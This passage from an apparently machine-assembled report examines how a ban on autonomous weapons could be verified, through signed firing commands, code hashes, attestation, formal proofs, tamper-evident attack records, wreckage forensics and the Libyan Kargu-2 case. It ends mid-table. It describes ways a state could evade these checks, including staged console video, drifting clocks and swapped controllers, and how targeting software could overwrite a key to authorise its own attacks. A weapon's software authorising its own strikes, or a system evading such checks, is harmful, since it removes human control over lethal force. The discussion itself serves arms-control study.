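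Engineers have already flown something similar. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) describes a programme by the Pentagon's research agency to protect aircraft from hackers. It began with a hobbyist quadcopter whose software had no internal barriers, so a hacker who broke into one part could reach everything. The team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code and divided the software into sealed partitions. It then did the same for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Professional hackers attacked the helicopter for six weeks without success. DARPA then gave them control of the camera's partition, but they could not get out of it, even during a flight with two test pilots on board. In August 2021, six months after Mittelsteadt's report, hackers at the DEF CON conference failed to take over the quadcopter, according to a mailing-list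 post by Gernot (2021).

In Mittelsteadt's terms, the camera partition was a quarantine zone, and nothing inside it could reach the flight controls. The pilots noticed no loss of performance, which partly addresses the worry that checkpoints would slow a weapon down. But DARPA was defending its own aircraft against outsiders, whereas treaty inspectors would have to guard against cheating by the owner, who designed the partitions and keeps the aircraft between inspections.

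### Tracing the chips

A state that will not show any code might still let inspectors look at the circuit boards. Mittelsteadt suggests searching them for AI chips, processors designed to run neural networks. These chips do many simple calculations at once, round numbers more coarsely than ordinary processors, and have their memory close by. If the firing subsystem has no AI chip and no connection to one, AI probably does not control it.

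Mittelsteadt calls looking for a specialized AI chip a blunt first check, because an ordinary processor can also run a neural network, only more slowly, and may be fast enough for a small drone. The opposite error, mistaking a remotely operated drone for an autonomous one, has become common since 2021 because many remotely operated drones now carry an AI chip for terminal guidance. An inspector who finds the chip therefore learns little and still has to establish what it can control.

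Separating the recognition processor from the weapon works best on a drone that launches missiles or drops bombs, where the designer can connect the processor to the camera but not to the weapon release. This is much harder on an FPV drone with a warhead that explodes on impact, because the same processor has to steer the drone during terminal guidance, and steering determines what it hits. The designer could still require a human to arm the warhead. Once it was armed, however, software in a quarantine zone would be guiding the drone, and the inspector could not tell whether it would stay on the pilot's target or look for another. Verification zones are therefore weakest for these FPV drones, the type Ukraine makes in the largest numbers.

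### Showing that the code has not changed

Since an owner can replace software soon after an inspection, Mittelsteadt proposes recording a hash of the approved code. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters, and changing one letter produces an entirely different hash. The inspector keeps the hash, computes it again on the next visit and compares the two. Nobody can reconstruct the code from the hash, so the owner loses little if the hash leaks.

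A cheating state might try to write a lawful program and an unlawful one with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) attempts for SHA-256. A computer that made a billion billion attempts a second would need roughly ten trillion years. Mathematicians have broken older hash functions by finding shortcuts, so a treaty would need a procedure for replacing the hash function.

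Lying about the hash is much easier. If an inspector asks the drone's main computer for it, altered software can reply with the original software's hash. Engineers deal with this through attestation, in which a separate protected chip computes the hash of the code before it starts, then signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The inspector sends a new random number each time, and the chip includes it in the signed reply, so the owner cannot replay an earlier answer.

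Attestation moves the problem to the protected chip. Inspectors may suspect that the owner has tampered with it, while the owner may suspect that a chip supplied by the inspectors is a spying device. The United States and Russia had a similar difficulty with the measuring equipment for their New START nuclear treaty. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that inspectors who supplied equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it, and stored it between visits. According to the paper, proving that such equipment is genuine is still an open problem in arms control.

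Hashing becomes more practical if inspectors apply it only to the firing code. An army at war has to update a drone's navigation and radio software whenever the enemy changes its jamming, and each update would change a hash of all the drone's software. But the firing code could stay the same for years. A designer could store it on a read-only chip, so that changing the code would mean replacing the chip.

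Mittelsteadt also considers obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but people cannot understand it. Inspectors could then compare copies of the program itself. This method is weaker because DARPA estimated that breaking the best techniques of the time took about a day.

Inspectors could also detect changes by monitoring the faint electromagnetic radiation, called Van Eck radiation, that a processor gives off as it runs. A sensor beside the processor would first learn the patterns that approved code produces, then raise an alarm when it detected an unfamiliar one. The sensor would not have to read the code, so the owner might accept it. Mittelsteadt cites DARPA-funded research in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time.

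A detector needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. If one flight in a hundred set off a false alarm, an army that flew 10,000 drones a day would have to explain 100 alarms a day. Mittelsteadt notes that ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming can all alter what a sensor picks up, and jammers are common on a front line. Emissions might also fail to reveal that an engineer had retrained a network to attack people instead of vehicles, because the processor may go on doing the same calculations with different numbers. A sensor would probably work better on a firing processor that runs one short program.

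### A drone that needs a signed command

Suppose a treaty requires a human to order every attack, and a state builds a drone with two small missiles. Only a separate processor, the firing controller, can launch them. The operator's control station stores a private key, a long secret number, and the controller stores the matching public key.

1. The operator selects a target on the screen and presses a switch.
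2. The control station writes a short message with the drone's identity, the target, the time and a serial number. It uses the private key to compute a signature for the message.
3. The controller checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the message is meant for this drone, is less than five seconds old by the controller's own clock and has a new serial number.
4. If everything is correct, the controller launches one missile. Otherwise it does nothing.

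The public key can verify a signature but not create one, so software elsewhere in the drone cannot forge an order, however sophisticated it is. The serial number prevents that software from reusing an old order. The table lists what an inspector would have to examine.

| What the inspector examines | What a good result establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring of the launch circuit | Only the controller can launch a missile | Whether the owner later adds another path |
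| The controller's code | It launches only after a valid command | Whether other drones have the same code |
| The public key and every means of changing it | Software in the quarantine zones cannot install a key of its own | Who has the private key |
| The control station | The private key stays in one device, which signs when someone presses the switch | Whether that person has considered the target |

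The row on changing the key matters because hackers have exploited this weakness. In a demonstration of the quadcopter's original software, they got in through the video camera, overwrote the keys that protected its radio link, and flew the drone to their own base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. If a firing controller had the same flaw, the drone's own targeting software could replace the public key and then sign its own orders.

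The inspector has to check the control station as carefully as the drone, because a key is only data, and a computer with a copy can sign commands as well as a person can. The station can keep its key in a chip that never releases it, as a bank card does, but the inspector also has to check that no program can operate the switch.

Even a perfect controller can confirm that the operator signed an order to attack a certain truck, but not that the missile will go to that truck. The software that aims the missile may be in a quarantine zone, and an inspector would have to see it too. Many states would consider that software too sensitive to show.

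The design also has a military drawback, because the drone needs a working radio link at launch. An army that expects heavy jamming would want an emergency mode that skips the signature, like Spider's "battle override". Inspectors would have to look for such a mode and make sure the owner had removed it.

If every check succeeds, the inspector knows that this drone launches only when someone or something uses the key, at least on the day of the inspection. That can support a ban on weapons that fire without a human command, but it cannot show that a human exercised judgement. An operator who glances at the screen and approves each target that software suggests produces the same valid signatures as one who studies the video for ten minutes. Evidence of judgement has to come from records of particular attacks.

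### Proofs of the firing software

Someone still has to confirm that the controller's code has no flaw that would let it fire without a valid signature. Tests can find such flaws but cannot show that none are left. A formal proof can show this because it is a mathematical argument, checked by a computer, that a program has a stated property whatever input it receives. DARPA's partitions relied on such proofs, which used to take specialists years to write.

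AI made such proofs much easier to produce in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, in a project with the firm Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors at 239 entry points for inputs of less than 64 megabytes. A typical proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). At that ratio, a firing controller with 3,000 instructions would need a proof of about 100,000 lines, which a computer can check without anyone reading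 it.

A treaty would need proof that a controller cannot fire without permission, though, and a controller that never crashes could still do so. A Google DeepMind project came closer to this kind of proof. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents proved the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. The proof covered a small test program for one-to-one messages and not Signal's whole software library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. But a firing controller would be a small program too, and much of its work would be cryptographic. The claim that the same methods would work on weapons is a fairly modest inference from these two projects.

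The main attraction for rival governments is that they would not have to trust each other's experts or the AI that wrote the proof. The owner could hand over the controller's compiled code with the proof, and each government could check the proof on its own computers. Because the proof would apply to the compiled code itself, inspectors could use a hash of that code to check whether it is in the drone.

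Governments would still have to agree on what to prove. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, objects to calling any software "formally verified" without naming the property proved, and notes that people must also trust the processor model on which a proof relies. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of Runtime Verification, a company that does such work, find in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficulty has moved from writing proofs to stating the right property. If negotiators required the controller to fire only after a valid signature but forgot to restrict who can change the key, the proof could be correct and the drone could still authorise itself. A proof about the code would also not reveal an extra wire to the launch circuit.

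### Inspecting drones by the million

Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year. If an inspector needed an hour to open each one, trace its wiring and check its hash, inspecting them all would take 10 million hours, or more than 6,000 people working full-time for a year. Few governments would pay for that, but inspectors could examine a random sample instead. If a fraction f of the drones breaks the rules, a sample of n drones has a probability of 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of including at least one that does. With 10,000 illegal drones among 10 million, f is 0.001, and a sample of 3,000, which two inspectors could check in a year, has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

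The drones' low price makes inspection easier, because inspectors could take the sampled ones apart completely. At $500 each, 3,000 drones cost $1.5 million, so destroying a few would be a much smaller loss than destroying samples of AI data centre hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of checks on AI data centres, describes inspections there as feasible now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgement that the strictest form of auditing, which includes destroying hardware samples, is not yet feasible.

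Sampling fails if a state sends lawful drones to the inspected depots and keeps illegal ones elsewhere. Inspectors could sample at the factory instead, but soldiers often modify small drones in workshops near the front. Existing models would also need a redesign before inspectors could examine the firing subsystem separately. Mittelsteadt expects states to introduce verification zones gradually as they develop new weapons.

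Governments also worry about what inspectors would learn. According to an article in War on the Rocks, each additional measure of assurance about AI may expose strategically valuable information, and trying to limit that exposure leaves more doubt about compliance. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools can make rules on AI credible without making states reveal their secrets. Harack's optimism seems justified for the firing controller, since its security depends on the private key, and an enemy who knew the whole design still could not forge a command without it. But Mittelsteadt warns that opening any code gives enemies a chance to find flaws in it. A visit to a depot would also show how many drones an army has and where it keeps them, which matters a great deal in wartime.

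The most serious limit is still that an owner who cannot alter the firing code can replace the whole controller after the inspection. Seals would reveal this only if an inspector saw the drone again, and most small attack drones never come back. The method is better suited to large drones, which armies keep for years at known bases.

Even so, a controller that nobody can reprogram would delay a state that decided to cheat. If technicians needed an hour to open each drone and replace its sealed controller, converting 10,000 drones at 20 stations would take three weeks instead of the 42 hours needed to load new software. The state would also need 10,000 replacement controllers, though it could make those in secret beforehand.

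## Establishing after an attack whether a human decided it

Because an owner can alter a drone after an inspection, Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, proposed that the owner prove a human had decided each attack, rather than prove that the drone could not attack on its own. The owner can do this with records made at the time. Outsiders without access to such records have to rely on witnesses, sensors and wreckage, which settled very little in the best-known case, in Libya.

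### What the console and the weapon record

Gubrud and Altmann designed the record scheme in 2013 for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on military robots. Altmann restated it in 2024 with some additions. The scheme checks compliance with a rule that a named human must command each attack by a remotely operated weapon. This is stricter than the control over an attack's limits that the GGE discussed. A commander who sent ten drones to find howitzers in a set area would break the rule, because nobody chose the individual howitzers.

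The scheme works as follows:

1. The operator's console saves the video and other data on the screen, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, and all commands. It also saves codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Physical keys could hold these codes, and the weapon would not work without them.
2. The army keeps the data from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the order to attack. This is the primary record.
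3. A recorder called a glass box stores a hash of that record, together with the time of the order. Unlike the makers of an ordinary black box, the makers of a glass box publish its hardware and software. The hash and the time form a "use of force identifier".
4. A second glass box, on the weapon, detects the launch of a missile or the firing of a gun. It stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data.
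5. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its identifier over the radio link to the weapon's glass box. Its presence there shows that the two were in contact.
6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and download the hashes and times. An army could also collect them on a national server and send them through a secure channel.
7. Months later, the organisation asks for the original record of a particular attack, which it has picked at random or because something looked suspicious. It computes the hash again and compares the result with the one it already holds.

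The delay is deliberate, because live monitoring could let an enemy obtain useful information, whereas video of a truck destroyed months earlier has little military use. Altmann expects the delay to be not much longer than a year. The army could also reveal only the details that the inquiry needs.

Until it makes a request, the organisation holds a register of weapons and a list of hashes and times. Someone who stole the list could read the times but not the hashes, although Gubrud and Altmann expected a thief to find only gibberish. A thief who also knew which console had produced which entries could work out how often each unit attacked and at what hours. An army at war might object to that risk even if its videos stayed secret.

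### One attack, three outcomes

Suppose a pilot is flying a large missile-carrying drone that returns to base after each mission. She selects an enemy truck at 14:02:40 and presses the firing switch 25 seconds later. The table shows this attack and two ways of breaking the rules, with invented times and the first four characters of invented hashes.

| | Compliant attack | Altered record | Missile fired first |
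|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the command (console's glass box) | 14:03:05.2 | 14:03:05.2 | 14:03:08.4 |
| Time of the launch (weapon's glass box) | 14:03:05.9 | 14:03:05.9 | 14:03:05.9 |
| Hash stored after the attack | 9f3c | 9f3c | c27a |
| Hash of the record handed over later | 9f3c | 41d8 | c27a |
| Finding | Command 0.7 seconds before launch; record unchanged | Record changed | Launch 2.5 seconds before command |

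In the second case, the truck was an ambulance, and the army edited the video before handing it over. The organisation can tell that the record has changed but not what the original contained. A damaged disk would have the same effect, so a treaty would have to require backup copies and state what happens when a party cannot produce an intact one.

In the third case, software launched the missile and the pilot pressed the switch afterwards. The record is genuine, and the video shows her hand on the switch. Only a comparison of the two times reveals the breach, so the clocks must agree closely. A clock that loses 20 millionths of a second every second falls 1.7 seconds behind in a day. If nobody corrected the console's clock for two days, the command would appear to have come first. Satellite signals normally keep such clocks accurate, but jammers block them near the front.

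A matching hash also doesn't show that the original record was true. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person. A soldier can lend someone a key, and a state could feed the console staged video. The state would have to stage the video during the attack, before anyone knew whether the organisation would ask about it, and the pictures would have to fit the weapon's own data. This would take a lot of work for each attack, although image generators have made it much easier to fake a convincing pair of hands than it was in 2013.

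### Large numbers of attacks

Altmann argues that the scheme would be cheap because armed forces already record their remote attacks. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, for example, reported 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025 (*Army of Drones Bonus program delivers results*) and an even higher number for part of 2026 (*Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*). Units earn points for verified strikes and exchange them for new equipment. They save a video of each result in the DELTA combat information system, and a government fund checks it, according to the ministry's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes*.

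The scheme would need a manageable amount of storage. A hash and a time take up about 40 bytes, so a million identifiers would need about 40 megabytes. The full records might need 100 megabytes each, or 100 terabytes for a million, which a small server can store.

However, Ukrainian units submit their videos to prove that a drone hit something. The videos don't show who selected the target, and a unit has little reason to submit an attack that missed. An army would have to add the view of the operator's hands, the identity codes and the glass boxes, and include failed attacks. Altmann considers the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. That is true for a drone that costs millions, but if a glass box cost $20, fitting one to each of 10 million small drones a year would cost $200 million annually.

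### Drones that do not come back

Most small attack drones explode on the target, which would destroy a glass box on board. Altmann suggests that these drones instead send their data to the control station before impact, and that the station store both hashes. The drone then needs no box, which also removes most of the cost.

But this change weakens the check on timing. Two separate devices recorded the missile drone's command and launch, whereas when a drone destroys itself, both records are in the owner's console, so a dishonest owner would have to tamper with only one device.

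Jamming may also cut the radio link just before the drone strikes. The console's record would then stop after the pilot locked the drone on to a truck. That is reasonable evidence that a human chose the truck, but it doesn't show whether the drone hit that truck or switched to another. Investigators could compare the last picture the drone sent with the place where it exploded, if they could get there.

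If a large drone loses its link after firing, the console's identifier never reaches the weapon's glass box. The missing identifier could mean that the link was jammed or that no console was involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a fictional exercise in which a search-and-rescue drone carries a chip that checks each manoeuvre against a mission plan, which a human has approved with a cryptographic signature. The chip returns its records when the drone reconnects. The paper leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. An armed version could keep a good record through an hour of jamming, but the human would have approved the plan and not each attack. It would therefore suit a treaty that required limits on autonomous weapons better than one that required a human command for every shot.

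Records on a drone pilot's console can also be lost, because pilots work within reach of enemy artillery and a shell that hits their shelter may destroy whatever the army has not yet copied. Since some records would be lost this way even if the army were honest, a dishonest army could falsely claim the same reason for missing records. Copying records frequently to a server in the rear would reduce how many it could claim to have lost.

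### Weapons outside the register

The scheme covers only weapons that a state registers. A hidden drone with no glass box leaves no identifier, so the treaty organisation would have to learn of the attack from someone else, such as a survivor or a journalist.

The organisation could then look for an identifier that matches the time of the attack, but in a large war it would nearly always find one. Ukraine's 2025 total averages one confirmed strike every 38 seconds. The organisation would therefore have to request the records of all attacks around that time and check whether any gave the right location. Gubrud (2014) suggested that records could be tied to places as well as times, which would shorten the search.

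If no record fits, the accused state can still say that the drone belonged to somebody else. Both sides in Ukraine use many of the same parts, so the denial might be hard to refute. But if investigators can trace the wreck to the state, they don't need to establish how the drone chose its target, because using an unregistered weapon would itself be a breach. This may be the scheme's most useful feature, since it is much easier to prove that a weapon was unregistered than to prove how its software chose a target.

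### Operators who approve without judging

Under Gubrud and Altmann's standards, the commander must have enough information to tell fighters from civilians and to weigh the likely harm, and must otherwise hold fire. The operator must take one unmistakable action to select a target, at least when there is any doubt about which one is meant, and another to attack it. The commander may not rely on software to recognise targets or to process raw data. Taken literally, the condition on raw data would rule out almost any modern drone camera, because software sharpens and compresses the picture before anyone sees it.

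The records would help expose an operator who merely approves the machine's choices. Suppose the video shows software drawing a box around a vehicle and the operator pressing the switch a second and a half later, 40 times in an hour. An investigator could fairly conclude that nobody was judging those targets. The reports about Lavender, the Israeli targeting database, depended on what officers told journalists, whereas here the organisation could measure the operator's response time from the records.

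A single quick decision proves much less. A pilot who has followed a tank for 20 minutes may need only a second to decide. If the primary record begins just before she selects the tank, it leaves out the 20 minutes that would clear her. A treaty would therefore need longer records than the 2013 paper describes, or a right to ask for the earlier video. Even a long record shows only what was on the screen and what the operator did, and she may have looked at the picture for a full minute without considering the attack.

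### What remains untested

Altmann's 2024 article calls the scheme a general concept that still needs development and testing. Engineers would first have to build glass boxes and try them in simulations. The rules for drones that destroy themselves and for automatic defensive guns are unfinished. The 2013 version would have recorded these guns to show that an accountable person was supervising them. Altmann also wants a systematic study of how a state might cheat. This is probably the most important gap, because the tricks described so far, such as a staged video or a slow clock, are only the obvious ones.

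Governments would need to be involved in hardware trials. Altmann points to earlier nuclear weapons projects, such as one in which Britain and Norway rehearsed checks on the dismantling of a warhead. Two rivals could also try the scheme without a treaty by giving their hashes to an intermediary that both trust. If one later accused the other of letting a machine open fire, the intermediary could confirm that a recording was authentic.

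The delay would matter in a crisis. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states may want to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop, particularly to avoid an escalation that no human intended. A record that arrives after eight months would be too late to prevent such an escalation. A government could release a video early to calm its opponent, but it would have to decide quickly that the benefit justified revealing secrets.

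### Investigating without the owner's help

A state that rejects or breaks the treaty will not hand over its records. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) asks what others could learn without them, drawing on a longer study, Kallenborn and Plichta's *Sherlock Drone*. Traditional arms control focuses on detecting production, because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons need special materials and equipment. Autonomous weapons can be built without these, as hobbyists have shown with paintball turrets that pick their own targets, so Kallenborn would look for evidence of use instead.

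Reaction speed is one indicator of whether a human made the decision. If a truck drives out of a barn and a drone turns towards it within a tenth of a second, no pilot made that decision. To measure this, an observer needs good sensors and has to know when the truck first came into the drone's view. An army that wants to cheat can also program the software to wait ten seconds. That would sacrifice the advantage of speed, but this would matter little to an army that wants autonomy mainly to defeat jamming.

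The number of simultaneous attacks can also indicate whether humans decided on them. Suppose drones strike 200 separate targets in 60 seconds, and a human needs 15 seconds to decide on each. One operator can make four decisions in that minute, so the attack needs 50 operators. If intelligence shows that the unit has only ten operators, software probably made most of the decisions.

The result depends heavily on the assumed decision time. At 5 seconds per decision, 17 operators would be enough, but at 30 seconds the attack would need 100. Outsiders also rarely know how many pilots were on duty. Above all, a human could have chosen every target before the attack. One planner could enter 200 sets of coordinates the evening before, at 15 seconds each, in 50 minutes, and the drones would then fly to those fixed points.

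Observers can sometimes rule out preset coordinates by watching how the drones react. If the targets are trucks that scatter when the first one explodes, and each drone follows a different truck, the drones cannot simply be flying to coordinates set the previous evening, but fifty pilots could still be steering them. Altmann lists similar signs, such as a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly direct, as reasons for the treaty organisation to ask for records.

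### What wreckage can reveal

Armies that use many drones also lose many, and their enemies collect the remains. Kallenborn considers the absence of two parts especially informative. A drone with no means of receiving commands must have flown without a pilot, and one with no AI chip probably did not recognise targets by itself, though finding such a chip proves little.

A drone without a receiver may still have flown to coordinates that a human chose, as many cruise missiles do. Investigators also have to rule out that the receiver burned or fell off, or that an operator controlled the drone through an optical fibre. It is safer to look for any processor that could analyse pictures fast enough than only for a specialised chip. Even if the drone had no such processor, software on the ground may have chosen the target and sent the commands.

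A drone's surviving memory card may hold flight logs, altitudes, pictures and video. A log that recorded each change of mode and each command would come close to showing whether a human decided the attack. Data from commercial drones is often easier to read because investigators know the components and software. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and a log that an enemy has handled can be challenged as a forgery.

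Kallenborn also mentions intercepted orders. A recording of an officer telling a crew to launch drones into a valley and let them find targets would be strong evidence of intent. But the government that holds the recording may keep it secret to protect the source. Public doctrine and training programmes only show whether an accusation is plausible.

The Russian V2U attack drone shows how much this kind of evidence can establish. Ukraine's defence intelligence reported that the V2U uses AI to search for and select targets (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). It runs on a Chinese minicomputer with an NVIDIA processor. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. It cites Ukrainian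 analysis that found no parts for operator control in intercepted V2Us. It also cites observers who saw the drones select targets independently and fly in groups, apparently using painted markings to recognise each other.

Earlier reports on the V2U partly conflict with this. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* adds that a pilot can use this connection to take manual control. The Russians may have removed the modem from later versions, which would explain the difference. If a drone had a modem, investigators could not tell from the hardware alone whether a pilot was flying it. They might be able to tell from the mobile operator's records, since live video would have used far more data than an idle connection.

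TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes a similar account of a drone that carried only a camera and a computer, but notes the lack of independent confirmation. Most of the evidence on both drones comes from Ukraine, which has the wrecks but is also at war with Russia. The evidence that the V2U is autonomous is still fairly strong, because its missing parts and its observed behaviour both suggest it. But this evidence concerns a type of drone, and a tribunal judging one attack would need evidence from that attack.

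The table compares the methods.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's record with a matching hash and correct times | A registered console sent a command before the weapon fired | Whether the operator exercised judgement; attacks by unregistered weapons |
| Very fast reaction | No human decided at that moment | Whether a slower attack was autonomous too |
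| More attacks than the operators could decide | Somebody or something decided in advance, or software decided during the attack | The true number of operators; preset coordinates |
| No receiver in the wreck | Nobody controlled the drone after launch | Whether a human had already chosen the target |
| No processor able to analyse pictures | The drone did not recognise the target itself | Whether software elsewhere did |
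| Flight log | Which mode the drone was in and what commands it received | Whether someone forged or erased entries |
| Intercepted order | What the commander intended | What the drone actually did |

The owner's record is the only evidence in the table that can routinely clear an army wrongly accused of letting a machine choose a target. Outsiders can seldom prove that a human made the choice, though they may occasionally prove that a machine did. The closest they can come to proving a human decision is to show that the drone had no image processor, and fewer drones lack one each year.

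### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described how the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back Khalifa Haftar's forces in 2020. It wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys came under attack from uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge to its target. According to the panel, the users had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link to an operator.

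News reports presented this as possibly the first time a drone had attacked people without instructions. The panel's wording is less definite. It refers to remotely flown aircraft "or" autonomous weapons, so either could have carried out any particular attack, although the next paragraph mentions continual harassment by both. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the panel did not say for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer quoted in the AI Incident Database, noted that the report did not make clear whether the Kargu-2 had been in autonomous or manual mode.

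The published evidence is thin. The annex on the Kargu-2 is an infographic about the weapon. A general note to that part of the report lists confidential military sources, UN reporting, published studies, the panel's own analysis and social media, without specifying which supports the claim about autonomy. Aviation Week's *UN* attributed the claim to a single confidential source, but the relevant footnote follows a sentence about electronic jamming and may refer only to that. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French commentary, notes that war and the pandemic had forced the panel to work mostly remotely. It expresses doubt that anyone could have established full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals.

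The panel did not need to establish whether a human had decided the attack, because its job was to monitor an arms embargo. It listed the transfer of the Kargu-2 as a violation by Turkey, and the transfer would have been a violation even if a pilot had flown every one. As with a mine, the panel only had to identify the weapon.

The manufacturer's statements did not settle the matter either. STM's chief executive denied that the drone attacked autonomously and said that an operator presses a button, according to The EurAsian Times. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* carries a similar denial from Turkey's head of defence procurement, but he acknowledged, according to Kallenborn, that Turkish platforms could use such technology. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reports that STM had previously advertised that the Kargu used machine learning to select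 and engage targets and that 20 of them could work together. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a comment from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives such advertising as little weight as the denials and concludes that it is impossible to say whether the attack was autonomous.

Better access to the wreckage might not have changed that. An investigator who opened a Kargu-2 would expect to find a receiver for an operator's commands and a processor that can classify objects, whichever mode the drone had been in. The panel published no reaction times and no count of drones per attack, so nobody can repeat the operator calculation for Libya. A flight log or a recording of the radio traffic could have helped, but none has become public.

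Under the record scheme, the treaty organisation would have asked the government in Tripoli for its records of attacks on the retreating troops. Matching records could have shown that a human had ordered each attack, and refusing to provide them would itself have breached the treaty. But the government would first have had to register the drones, even though they had reached it in violation of a UN embargo, and let inspectors visit its control stations.

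## How much verification a ban needs

Since 1999, governments have accepted that some parties to the Mine Ban Treaty may be hiding mines. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave more doubt about compliance, and how much doubt other states can accept depends on what they expect verification to achieve.

### Certainty, warning and deterrence

No arms treaty has made its parties certain that nobody is cheating. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft (2014) considers it unreasonable, even for nuclear weapons, to expect proof that no illegal warhead exists anywhere. Ifft helped negotiate several nuclear treaties for the United States and thinks their verification mostly worked anyway.

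American officials often settled for timely warning of serious violations. Paul Nitze, a nuclear negotiator and former deputy defence secretary, gave a well-known version of this standard, which Mittelsteadt quotes. If the other side broke a treaty "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to find out early enough to respond and deny it the benefit. The Arms Control Association applied much the same standard to the New START nuclear treaty in 2010. Inspectors who meet this standard may still miss small breaches.

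Critics thought this too lax. *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that verification had not deterred them. The physicist Allan Krass took the opposite view in a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. He warned that a system designed to catch every violation would pick up so many ambiguous signs that it would spread suspicion, when verification should also build confidence.

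Verification can also deter a government from cheating if the government sees a fair chance of exposure, even though inspectors would probably miss the breach. Suppose a government gains 1 from a breach, whether or not anyone finds out, and loses 4 if it is exposed. It can then expect to lose by cheating if the chance of exposure is above one in four. But if it loses only 0.5 from exposure, even certain exposure will not deter it. Outsiders uncovered Ukraine's use of mines at Izium, and the other parties did very little about it. Ifft calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification systems.

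### What a cheat gains, and how soon

A mine ban passes Nitze's test fairly easily, because only a very large hidden stock would matter and laying it would take time. If 100 teams each laid 500 mines a day, laying a million would take 20 days. Mines also mainly help an army hold ground, so a neighbour that learns of them late can usually recover whatever it has lost.

A country that cheated on a ban on autonomous weapons could gain a sudden advantage. An army with 10,000 suitable drones and 1,000 pilots can fly about 1,000 drones at once under remote control, but with targeting software it could fly all 10,000. Loading the software might take 42 hours, on the assumptions used earlier, and the work would look like routine maintenance. The army under attack would notice thousands of drones immediately, but it would have had no warning.

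The test is easier to pass in a long war, because months of autonomous attacks would leave wrecks and witnesses while the opponent still had time to respond. A state that fears a surprise attack could lawfully build defences against drones. It could also keep targeting software ready to load, but if every party did that, the ban would achieve little.

Krass suggested banning tests of weapons that are too small or mobile to count. For instance, satellites could have verified a ban on testing missiles with several independently aimed warheads, whereas it was very hard to tell from outside how many warheads a finished missile carried. A test ban works less well for drones, because engineers can test target recognition in the background during ordinary flights.

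Nitze's test also omits much of the purpose of a humanitarian ban. He was concerned with treaties whose parties feared losing a war. A mine that kills a child on a farm track has no military significance, so by his test nobody would need to detect it. A ban on autonomous weapons would serve both military security and the protection of civilians. A verification system could fail to prevent a surprise attack yet still expose an army that regularly let machines choose whom to kill. To protect civilians, the system mainly has to detect such a pattern before it has gone on for years.

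### How many attack records to check

If armies kept secure records of each attack, a treaty organisation could look for a pattern of violations by checking a random sample. Let f be the share of attacks that broke the rule. An attack chosen at random is lawful with probability 1 − f, and n such attacks are all lawful with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

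The table gives the sample size needed for three levels of confidence. To show the scale, it also converts each share into a number of strikes, based on the 819,737 drone strikes that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted in 2025. This does not imply that any of those strikes was unlawful.

| Share of attacks that break the rule | Violations in 819,737 attacks | Records for a 50% chance | Records for a 90% chance | Records for a 99% chance |
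|---|---|---|---|---|
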